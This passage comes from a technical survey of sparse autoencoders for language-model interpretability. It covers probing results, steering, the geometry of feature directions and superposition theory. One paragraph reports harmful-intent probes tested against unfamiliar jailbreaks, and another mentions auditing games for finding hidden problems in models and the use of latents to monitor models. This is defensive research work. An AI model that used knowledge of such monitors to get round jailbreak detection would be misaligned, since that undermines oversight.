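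*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests latents on probing, a task where they might have an advantage. A linear probe on the full activation has thousands of weights to fit and may fit chance patterns in its training data. If latents match concepts, a probe that uses only 16 or 128 of them should need fewer examples and be less affected by bad ones.

They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, on subjects ranging from athletes' sports to whether a headline made the front page, and ran most of their tests on Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, once with latent probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on new test data.

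With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Having latent probes available brought no meaningful gain with few examples or very unequal classes either. When the researchers corrupted some of the labels, or tested on altered text such as translations, they compared latent probes directly with ordinary logistic regression, and the latent probes did worse on average. In a post about the work, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team wrote that early gains for latents kept disappearing once they built a strong baseline.

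Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a safety task. In a 2025 post, Lewis Smith (who also wrote the essay on the feature hypothesis), Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect users' harmful intent. They tested the probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and on harmless requests that look harmful. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, including on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap.

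Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on the new prompts than probes trained on the original activations. So the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information, and choosing better latents from it wouldn't recover it. The team moved most of its effort to other methods but kept autoencoders as one of its tools.

### Steering and explanation since then

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, suggested that people had been steering with the wrong latents. They took the tokens that a latent's decoder direction most favours and tested whether the latent is active on those tokens and whether amplifying it makes the model produce them. Latents that score well on the second test steer much better than those that mainly respond to the tokens, which steer poorly even when they look relevant to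 the concept. This fits Liu and Deng's distinction between recognising and predicting.

Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) replaced the automated labels with tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched latents to tags, kept the best 50 pairs for each site, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. Several sites yielded latents that steered about as well as AxBench's fine-tuned models, although prompting still did better. Filtering latents by their effect on the output improved steering only slightly, so most of the gain came from the better match between latent and label.

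The comparison with fine-tuning isn't quite fair, however. The fine-tuning scores came from AxBench's original concepts, while the latents were tested on new and often simpler ones, on which prompting also improved. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best pairs, whereas AxBench sampled labels at random. They did show that some latents have effects that match a human label well, which a poor average had obscured.

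*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggests another reason for weak steering. Choosing the latents that correlate best with the desired behaviour misses others that point in a similar direction to a trained probe and steer about as well. If feature splitting has spread a concept over several latents, using only one of them probably understates what the dictionary contains.

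Researchers have had more success with latents when they didn't know what they were looking for. Smith and colleagues discovered from latents that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and that probes could rely on those differences. Anthropic's researchers used autoencoders in an auditing game, where investigators search for a hidden problem in a model. The company has since used latents to monitor its own new models.

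These successes also need to be compared with simpler methods. In the auditing game, searching text by meaning also worked well, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could expose faults in datasets too. One of the best-known applications removed gender bias from a classifier by ablating latents, but deleting gendered words from the text also did well on that task. Sparse autoencoders have a clearer advantage in stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled examples are scarce. Both Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues mention this advantage, though Smith and colleagues regard such cases as somewhat niche.

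### From usefulness to reality, and back

Korznikov and colleagues write that negative results on practical tasks cast doubt on whether autoencoders recover meaningful features. How much doubt they cast depends on the task. In the coloured-shapes example, the dictionary of six latents is correct by definition, but no single latent can flag every shape that is blue or square, because "blue" misses the red squares and "square" misses the blue circles. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn the sum of the two directions. The correct dictionary therefore does worse than the probe when limited to one latent, but matches it when allowed to use two.

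Harmful intent may be a concept of this sort, assembled from many things the model represents. Smith and colleagues allow for this explanation and equally for the possibility that the model does represent harmful intent as a single concept, which the autoencoder missed. The poor performance of single latents is consistent with both. The information missing from the reconstruction is better evidence against the dictionary, because a complete dictionary would have kept it.

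*Position* instead distinguishes acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. In steering and probing, somebody already knows the concept and can label examples of it, which gives an advantage to methods trained on those examples. An autoencoder can propose concepts that nobody thought to label, such as an unnoticed cause of bias or an unexpected predictor of disease. On this view, the negative results come from tasks to which autoencoders were never especially suited. This is a reasonable defence of their usefulness, but a newly discovered pattern may still be a property of the text that plays no part in the model's computation.

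The usefulness of a feature is even weaker evidence that it is real. Prompting was the best method of steering in AxBench, though a prompt is not a unit inside the model. Counting words detected concepts almost as well as the best latent, without looking inside the model. In one layer of Gemma, autoencoders whose directions were kept close to random ones edited facts about as well as fully trained autoencoders. Realists reply that steering often has the effect a latent's label predicts. That evidence is open to the same doubt, because a strong enough push can have the predicted effect even if the latent's direction only partly overlaps with the one the model uses. Effects at the strengths at which latents normally activate are harder to explain away. So far, the evidence for such effects is good for some latents and poor for others that had seemed well established.

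### Meaning as a place in a causal chain

Solinsky and Pakhomov propose defining a latent's meaning partly by how the model uses it. They treat the prompt as a stimulus and the model's next tokens as a response. Latents are intermediaries between the two, and get their meaning from the causal chains they take part in. Calling a latent "plural" then means that plural nouns in the prompt increase its activation, which makes plural verbs more likely in the output.

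Showing that a model uses a feature takes more than a list of passages that activate it. Testing only "is" against "are" could pick up a latent that tracks tense, so the researchers measured the latents' effect on 367 pairs of verb forms. Several latents were narrower than they looked. One responds only to plural nouns for people, and the model uses another only when other words stand between the subject and the verb.

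Steering one latent in the fifth layer of Pythia-70M to a high value reliably produces plural verbs. But in a phrase like "the dogs that the cat sees", the latent's natural value depends on "cat" and not on "dogs", so the model can't be using it to choose the verb that goes with "dogs". Steering alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about the latent's role. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore also require that a latent's natural values differ clearly between contexts where its supposed role applies and those where it doesn't.

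A latent in the first layer passed both checks. Lowering its activation on a plural noun made the model choose singular verbs, and this worked better than raising it on a singular noun to get plural verbs. The researchers conclude that Pythia marks the plural and treats the singular as the default, which a label such as "plural noun" would not have conveyed.

Under this proposal, the latents of untrained models mean nothing, however easy they are to label, because no sensible pattern connects their causes to their effects. The latents of the shuffled one-layer transformer fit this description because their effects on the output were unpredictable.

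But the causal account assumes a dictionary, so it can't be used to choose one. "Blue square" has causes and effects just as "blue" and "square" do, and a dictionary of nine such combinations would have nine genuine sets of causal chains. The account also distinguishes latents that other methods treat as the same. If latents from two training runs are active on the same words but change the output differently, they have different meanings by this definition, even though their labels match.

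## How feature directions are arranged

Each latent adds its own direction to the activation, so we can treat a dictionary as thousands of points, one for each direction. If neighbouring points have related meanings, we may learn something about the model from their arrangement that we couldn't learn from any single latent. But latents that are close by one measure can be far apart by another.

### Three kinds of closeness

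Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three measures. One is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions. Another compares the changes in the model's output when each latent is ablated. The third measures how much two latents are active together:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}$$

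Here $z_j$ and $z_k$ are the strengths of the two latents on the same token. The value is 1 if the strengths are always in the same ratio and 0 if the latents are never active together.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents' similarity in direction can differ completely from their joint activity, even in dictionaries that reconstruct every activation exactly. Suppose one latent responds to "the" in physics and another to "the" in mathematics, and both add the same direction. Their cosine similarity is 1, but their joint activity is 0 because they never respond to the same token. Conversely, two perpendicular latents that are active on the same tokens in a fixed ratio have a cosine similarity of 0 and a joint activity of 1.

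If the model's output were a linear function of the activation, with matrix $J$, the similarity of two latents' effects would be

$$\rho \cdot \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k)$$

Two latents would then count as similar only if they were active together and the map $J$ sent them to similar directions. Because $J$ can change angles, even perpendicular directions could have the same effect on the output.

Decoder directions show where latents write, but not how often they are active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* points out that an autoencoder can learn the correct direction for a latent that almost never becomes active because other latents are selected instead. Such a latent still counts as a full point in the cloud. Comparing latents by their joint activity avoids this problem, but the results depend on the text. Suvorikova and colleagues compared the activity of five autoencoders for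 a tiny story-writing model and found that the autoencoders differed about 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals.

### Related meanings at small angles

Bricken and colleagues pooled the directions from their dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents and plotted them in two dimensions. The latents for base64 formed one tight cluster, those for Arabic script formed another, and latents for many other contexts formed their own clusters. They concluded that latents with similar meanings point in similar directions.

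The map was not compared with one of random directions, but we can estimate what chance would produce. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, and the closest pair among 16,384 random directions would reach only about 0.25. Tight clusters would therefore not appear if the feature directions were spread evenly over the space.

The map is weaker evidence than the angles. Bricken and colleagues made it with UMAP, a method that links each point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points on a page to keep linked ones close together. Some distortion is unavoidable, because 512 perpendicular directions are all equally far apart in 512 dimensions, but at most three points can be equally far apart on a page. UMAP also rescales distances around each point, so two latents may appear side by side because neither has a closer neighbour, even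 if their directions are 70 degrees apart. The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them mean little, and the layout can change with the settings or the random seed. Researchers should check any cluster on such a map against the angles in the full space.

Some maps place latents by how similar their descriptions are, regardless of their directions. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had a language model describe each of 36,864 latents from the small model SmolLM2, then mapped the descriptions using a method based on UMAP. Two latents for punctuation could therefore appear together even if their directions are perpendicular.

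Templeton and colleagues saw neighbourhoods of related latents on their maps of Claude 3 Sonnet. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead measured clusters in the full space, using published dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. For Mistral, it linked any two directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. For each cluster of more than three latents, it then counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variation. The median cluster had 2.18 latents per component in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral, which suggests that several latents share a space with fewer dimensions than there are latents.

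The clusters are real, but the Mistral figure is only modest evidence that each one is nearly flat. The ratio would be about 1.25 to 1.5 even if the latents in a cluster differed from their average in unrelated ways, because the count leaves out a fifth of the variation and PCA subtracts the average.

Grouping latents by angle can also miss those that share a low-dimensional subspace. The three directions in the triangle example lie in one plane, but they are 120 degrees apart, so no method that looks for small angles would group them. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore groups directions by the subspace they share. It clusters directions rather than the activations of individual tokens because directions show which latents write to the same part of the residual stream.

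### Parallelograms

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) is the most detailed study of how feature directions are arranged. It examines dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B at three scales, called atoms, brains and galaxies.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms like the one in the word-vector example, where the step from "man" to "woman" should equal the step from "king" to "queen". They also accepted trapezoids, in which two steps have the same direction but different lengths. They computed the difference between every pair of vectors and then clustered the differences. If the model had one direction for "capital of", the steps from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern should fall in the same cluster.

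When Li and colleagues applied this method to decoder directions, they found "mostly noise". They then examined the model's activations on pairs of words with known relations, in an early layer where many latents each respond to a single token. These pairs, too, were usually far from forming parallelograms.

They attribute this to distractors, which are directions unrelated to the meaning of the words. In the first layer, the largest component of the differences mainly tracked how much longer one word's last token was than the other's. For example, suppose the step from a country to its capital has length 1, and each additional letter adds 0.3 in a perpendicular direction. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", but "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland". The two steps are then $(1, -0.3)$ and $(1, -2.1)$, which are 48 degrees apart but would be identical without the second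 coordinate.

Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to remove distractors. LDA finds directions that separate the groups widely while keeping the members of each group close together. After this step, the differences formed much tighter clusters, and the shapes were much closer to parallelograms and trapezoids.

However, LDA needs labels showing which word pairs belong together. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, it can find directions that separate arbitrary groups. To rule this out, one could shuffle the relation labels, or fit the directions on some word pairs and test them on others. Li and colleagues report no random baseline for this result. The result makes it plausible that word length hides relations in the model's activations, but it doesn't show that the latents form parallelograms.

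### Latents that are active together

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues tested whether latents that are active in the same documents also have similar directions. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 latents from layer 12, near the middle of the model, and ran 50,000 documents through it in blocks of 256 tokens. Two latents counted as occurring together if both were active anywhere in the same block. This is looser than the token-by-token measure above, so latents for two different words in physics texts could count as occurring together.

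They scored each pair with five measures. The one that matched the geometry best was the phi coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of blocks in which both latents are active, $b$ the number in which only the first is, $c$ the number in which only the second is, and $d$ the number in which neither is. The sums under the root count the blocks in which each latent is active or inactive, regardless of the other. Suppose two latents are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they occur together in 10 blocks, as expected by chance, $\phi$ is 0, and if they occur together in 80, it is 0.78. A simpler score, the share of blocks in which the latents are both active or both inactive, would be 0.82 in the chance case because both are usually inactive.

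Li and colleagues divided the latents into groups, or "lobes", using only these scores. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split mainly into a lobe for dialogue and short messages and a lobe for scientific papers. On a two-dimensional map of the directions, the lobes occupied different areas.

They also ran two tests that don't depend on the map. In one, they clustered the latents again by the cosine similarity of their directions. The overlap between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. In the other, they trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction and tested it on latents it hadn't seen. It outperformed the same classifier given random directions by 74 standard deviations.

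Shuffling rules out luck as the reason the two groupings agree, and the random directions rule out the possibility that a classifier would succeed on any cloud of points this size. With 16,000 latents, the chance scores hardly vary, so even a modest overlap would be many standard deviations away from them. The huge figures therefore don't mean that the two groupings match closely.

Neither test identifies the source of the lobes. If activations on code lie in a different part of the space from activations on prose, any latents that help to reconstruct code must point partly towards that region. An autoencoder trained on a random transformer would be a stricter comparison, because random layers also preserve much of the structure in their input. Latents with similar directions tended to occur together in both layer 0 and layer 12, but less strongly in layer 0, which hints that the model contributes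 something.

### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured how far the cloud of directions extends along each of its principal components. The spread along each component is an eigenvalue of the cloud's covariance matrix. They found that the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law:

$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}$$

A larger $\alpha$ means the directions are concentrated in fewer dimensions. Over the 100 largest components, $\alpha$ was 0.47 in layer 12, compared with 0.24 in layer 0 and 0.25 in layer 24. The hundredth eigenvalue is therefore about 11% of the first in the middle layer, but about a third near either end of the model. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer dimensions.

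The random comparison is a cloud drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction, so its first 100 eigenvalues would be nearly equal. The difference from this cloud rules out evenly spread decoder directions, but hardly anyone would expect those, because activations aren't evenly spread either. The eigenvalues also fall faster for decoder directions than for activations, which is more informative because it shows that the dictionary doesn't simply copy the shape of the data. However, the two sets of eigenvalues weight features differently. Common and strong features dominate the spread of activations, whereas each latent counts once among the decoder directions, even if it is rarely active.

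Li and colleagues used a stricter baseline to test for clustering. They estimated the entropy of the cloud of feature directions, which is lower when points bunch together, and measured how far it fell below the entropy of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. Both clouds have the same overall stretching, so stretching can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues report strong clustering, but they are inconsistent about how it varies between layers. They describe the middle layers as especially clustered and also as scoring lower on this measure, which by their definition would mean less clustering.

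### Sorting latents by their effects

In a one-layer model, a latent's direction almost determines its effect on the output, but in deeper models, later layers can give the same direction different effects depending on context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the effects of latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B vary, using three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents each.

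For each latent, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active, ablated it, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They scaled each list of changes to a vector $v_i$ of length 1 and calculated the average similarity between contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

If $C$ is close to 1, the latent pushes the output in the same direction every time. If $C$ is low, the method checks for looser patterns, such as one axis with effects in both directions, several distinct directions, or a low-dimensional subspace.

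Some of the latents they tested help the model recall a fact, such as which country a city is in. This table includes only the latents with enough data:

| Autoencoder | Latents tested | Some low-dimensional pattern | One consistent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 14.0% | 5 latents |
| TopK | 1,167 | 36.3% | 14 latents |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 30.3% | 6 latents |

The others are active in nearly every example of a task that depends on the prompt, such as repeating a word that followed an earlier phrase. Across four tasks and three dictionaries, Hoang and colleagues made 239 such selections, counting a latent again if they selected it for another task. The effects fitted no pattern in 159 cases, were diffuse in 74, and had one consistent direction in only three.

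The latents in this second group still affect the model's performance. On one task, ablating nine of them together in the TopK dictionary cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine others with similar activity left it at about 94%. Their varied effects make sense for copying, since a copying latent has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

Most latents in this study have no single effect, so they would have no fixed place on a map of effects, as they do on a map of directions. Two latents with the same direction could also have different typical effects if they are active in different contexts. But the categories describe how consistent each latent is, so they don't show how often latents with neighbouring directions have similar effects.

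### One dominant direction in larger models

The measurements by Li and colleagues and by Hoang and colleagues all come from one fairly small model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models with up to 70 billion parameters. They found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in middle-layer activations, which complicates repeating such work. This direction comes from extremely large values on a few tokens, often the first. Models use these values to control attention.

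An autoencoder could reconstruct this component with one latent, but TopK autoencoders usually spread it over several dozen. The triangle shows how. If the dominant direction is at 0 degrees, two equally strong latents at 60 and 300 degrees add up to a vector in that direction, because their sideways parts cancel. Their cosine similarity is −0.5, so a search for small angles would not group them, even though together they reconstruct the component. Another training run can produce latents whose sideways direction is at right angles to the first. The latents in one run then have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with those in the other.

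Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles, which make up only about 1% of live latents and almost never recur between runs. They can still dominate a ranking by importance, because ablating one leaves the sideways parts of the others uncancelled. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents that did the most damage when ablated had no match in another run. This qualifies the earlier finding that latents which recur matter more to the model. Across the whole dictionary, recurring latents still tend to be slightly more important, but in the most affected models the opposite is true at the very top of the ranking. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with hardly any change in reconstruction.

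The two Gemma models were the least affected, and in Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the top 50 recurred. Tiles are also too few to produce lobes that divide a whole dictionary, so they probably don't explain the results of Li and colleagues. They would be a greater concern in Qwen-2.5-7B, whose dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variation but left a third of the variation outside the dominant direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan recommend removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Removing it would also be sensible before measuring how latents are arranged in such a model.

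They also tested whether the latents unusually aligned with the dominant direction span the same subspace in each run. On a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones, the overlap was 0.27 in Pythia-6.9B, compared with 0.03 for random subspaces of the same size. In Qwen it was 0.36 compared with 0.04, and in GPT-2 it was 0.68 compared with 0.59. Sharing the dominant direction would add less than 0.01 in Pythia and Qwen. But real decoder directions aren't spread evenly as the random subspaces were, so any group of latents would probably show some of the extra overlap.

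### Individual latents or shared regions

The clusters, the lobes and the power law are evidence about regions of the space more than about whether the individual latents in them are real. Suppose a dictionary contains the triangle along with many other latents, and we rotate the triangle within its plane. This replaces the three original latents with different ones, but the cloud keeps the same spectrum, and the new latents still lie in the same region and are active on the same kinds of document. Changes of this kind throughout the dictionary could leave all three patterns in place.

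Parallelograms would be stronger evidence for individual latents, because they depend on the exact differences between particular directions. Rotating "king" but not "man", "woman" or "queen" would break the parallelogram. This is the only test the latents failed. The search among decoder directions found mostly noise, and the clearer parallelograms came from activations on words with known relations.

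A realist can reply that we should expect clusters if a model packs many related features closely together, as Bricken and colleagues conjecture. But we should also expect them if the model has a continuous region for a topic and the autoencoder divides it up arbitrarily, so we can't decide between these explanations from the clusters alone. Li and colleagues ask whether single latents are the most natural units, given that groups of them can be interpreted and studied in their own right.

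## Where the arrangement comes from

The oldest theory of how a model arranges its features predicts that they will spread out rather than cluster. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to store many features in few dimensions, and the feature directions ended up far apart. Later work has proposed several reasons why the features of real language models don't spread out in the same way.

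### Polygons and polytopes

An input to one of these toy models is a list $x$ of feature strengths. Each feature is usually absent, independently of the others, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list with a matrix $W$, whose columns $w_i$ are the feature directions, and then reconstructs it:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The entries of $W^\top W$ are the dot products between feature directions. As in the triangle example, ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative bias $b$ also removes small positive interference. Larger positive dot products still cause false readings, so training pushes the directions apart. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of finding how electrons that repel one another settle on a sphere.

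With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features didn't form a single evenly spread cloud. They formed small groups in perpendicular subspaces, so that features in different groups don't interfere. The researchers measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. For each direction in the triangle example, the formula gives $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$, as we would expect when three features share two dimensions. As the researchers varied the sparsity, the values clustered at a few fractions, which correspond to these shapes:

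| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove that once the features in the toy model use up all the available capacity, the space divides into perpendicular subspaces. Each feature lies entirely within one subspace, and the features in each subspace cover all its directions equally.

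Even spacing also helps in recovering features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies features that are either on or off. If there are $n$ features that switch on at random, and their directions are spread almost evenly over $d$ dimensions, the formula above almost always identifies the active ones as long as the number active at once is at most on the order of $d/\log n$. For the hardest combinations of features, this limit falls to the order of $\sqrt{d}$.

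Elhage and colleagues themselves thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

### Clusters and calendars

In real dictionaries, related latents cluster at small angles to one another. For features that occur independently, this arrangement causes the most false readings.

Ordered circles are harder still to explain. Language models place the twelve months on a circle in calendar order, and the days of the week on another. A toy model with unrelated features would be unlikely to put twelve of them in one plane, because neighbours would have a dot product of 0.87 and each feature would get only a sixth of a dimension. Even if it did, training would not favour calendar order, because swapping two equally common, unrelated features leaves the loss unchanged. Ignoring rotation and direction, calendar order is one of $11!/2$, or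 about 20 million, ways to arrange twelve items around a circle.

Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) argues from such cases that superposition is an incomplete theory of activations. Its thought experiment starts with a perfect dictionary of 100 million features, with an accurate label for each and no reconstruction error. If superposition were the whole story, we could build an equivalent activation space by giving those features any set of nearly perpendicular directions. But the copy would have no calendar circle and no clusters, and the post argues that a model could do less with it. Copying the original decoder matrix would preserve the geometry, but the matrix is a huge table of numbers that would itself need explaining.

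The post also suggests that the clusters, and even the success of sparse autoencoders, might be side effects of some other structure. If a space arranged sentences by meaning, those about blue boats would lie near others about boats and others about blue things. An autoencoder might then find a "blue" latent and a "boat" latent even if neither was a unit of the model. If so, the theory that explains the geometry might replace superposition rather than extend it.

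The argument is convincing about the order of the months, which no list of labels and activations would specify, but less convincing about whether the model needs that order. According to the post itself, a dataset contains far more structure than a model uses, and a powerful method can find structure the model can't use.

The post also anticipates the reply that correlations between features might determine how their directions are arranged. Elhage and colleagues had already found signs of this. When features in their toy models often occurred together, training tended to make their directions perpendicular. If there was no room for that, it placed them side by side, and with even less room it merged them into a single direction. These experiments are compatible with clusters, but they don't explain an ordered circle. All the features in a correlated group switched on together, so no two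 were more closely related than any other two.

### Similar effects on the output

Clusters could also form because features with similar effects tend to have similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues pointed out. For example, several features for full stops, each in a different kind of text, should all favour next tokens that begin with a space and a capital letter.

This prediction conflicts with results from toy models. Two of these full-stop features are never active on the same token, and Elhage and colleagues found that toy models tend to give mutually exclusive features a negative overlap. But a toy model only has to reconstruct its input. It doesn't predict a next word, so its features can't share effects on which word comes next. Bricken and colleagues concluded that real models pack related features more densely, and in a more structured way, than the toy models suggested.

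They offered this as a conjecture and didn't test it separately. In their one-layer model, latents with similar directions would have similar effects whatever caused the arrangement. A better test would be to change what follows full stops in some of the training text and see whether the directions move apart.

### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues returned to the toy model but replaced its artificial features with words from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each training example, called a bag of words, records which of the 10,000 words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, ignoring order and repetition. The features are therefore known, and they correlate as words do in real text.

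An autoencoder then compresses each list of 10,000 ones and zeros into a few hundred numbers and reconstructs it. It stands in for the language model here, and is not a sparse autoencoder: its middle layer is much narrower than its input, so it has to store words in superposition. It reconstructs word $i$ as

$$\hat{f}_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

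where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference, which can supply part of the right answer if words tend to occur together.

Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always occur together, and both are represented by the same vector, of length $1/\sqrt{2}$. When both are present, each gets a signal of 0.5 and interference of 0.5 from the other, which add up to the correct value of 1. If "December" ever occurs alone, "Christmas" also gets a reading of 0.5. A bias of −0.5 would remove this false reading, but it would also lower the correct reading from 1 to 0.5 when both words are present.

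The trained autoencoder made a similar compromise. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its reconstructed value was about 0.2, but in 81% of the test examples that contained the word, interference from words such as "December" brought the value closer to 1. The effect was even clearer for "Beatles", which the autoencoder could hardly reconstruct alone. In real passages, related words provided enough evidence for its reconstruction to explain more than half of the variation in whether "Beatles" was present.

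The months formed a circle in calendar order, with words such as "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel, because directions spaced evenly around a circle add up to zero. Prieto and colleagues also found the circle by applying PCA directly to the data columns for the twelve months, so the calendar order was present in the text before the autoencoder compressed it.

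### Weight decay and narrow bottlenecks

Whether the autoencoder uses helpful interference depends on the width of its middle layer, $m$, and on how strongly training penalizes large weights. Removing interference with ReLU requires each feature to have a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. The autoencoder can instead use the interference by projecting the input onto its $m$ leading principal components, and the squared weights then add up to only $m$. For 10,000 words stored in 200 dimensions, the total would be about 10,000 with the first method and 200 with the second.

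Weight decay, a standard part of training, penalises this total and so favours the second solution. So does a narrow middle layer, because it has too little room to keep unrelated words apart. Prieto and colleagues found clear clusters of related words with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800. Adding weight decay at 800 dimensions brought the clear clusters back.

They also generated data with twelve features whose correlations run in a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features in the pattern given by the leading principal components, which includes a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, as in the original toy models. With twelve, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others. The calendar circle and the toy models' shapes can therefore be solutions to the same problem at different degrees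 of compression.

In real text, the amount of compression also differs between words. As the researchers widened the middle layer, the months lost their ordered arrangement before the Roman numerals did, probably because the months are more common and training gives them more room. In an 800-dimensional model, a decoder without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, but recovering another 4,073 required the ReLU.

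Words that the autoencoder reconstructed badly also formed meaningful clusters. With 200 dimensions, it could only partially reconstruct many of the words for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, yet each subject's words had a separate region. A feature can therefore sit near related features before the model has room to represent it accurately, so its position is poor evidence that the model stores it as a separate unit.

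The bag of words is a simplification, because a language model has to predict the next token rather than list the words in a passage. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to report which words had appeared so far, which is much the same task. Helpful interference wouldn't explain why full-stop features from unrelated kinds of text have similar directions, since those features rarely occur in the same passage. Shared effects on the output remain the better explanation for that similarity.

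### Twelve months around a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why the correlations produce a circle in particular. They start with word embeddings, which give each word a single vector based only on the words that occur near it. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that common embedding methods approximately find the leading eigenvectors of this matrix:

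$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other, and $P_i P_j$ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. The entry is positive if the words occur together more often than they would by chance.

For Wikipedia text, the matrix entry for a pair of months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and March have about the same value as August and October, and December is as close to January as June is to July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount barely changes the value.

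To see how the symmetry leads to a circle, suppose that the entry is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of distance, down to 1/64 for months half a year apart. Write $C(k)$ for the entry at a distance of $k$ months, counting backwards as well as forwards. Now give month $j$ the value $\cos(30° \times j)$, which completes one wave over the year, and multiply this list of twelve values by the matrix. The result for month $j$ is

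$$\sum_k C(k)\cos\big(30°(j+k)\big) = \cos(30° j)\,\sum_k C(k)\cos(30° k)$$

The sine terms cancel because $C$ is the same in both directions. Multiplying by the matrix therefore only scales the cosine wave, here by 1.98, so the wave is an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. The same calculation for a sine wave gives the same eigenvalue.

Waves that repeat two or more times a year are eigenvectors too, but their eigenvalues are smaller, starting at 0.98 for two cycles. So is the list that gives every month the same value, but PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The two leading principal components are therefore the yearly cosine and sine, and month $j$ has coordinates proportional to

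$$\big(\cos(30° j),\; \sin(30° j)\big)$$

This puts the months on a circle in calendar order, 30 degrees apart.

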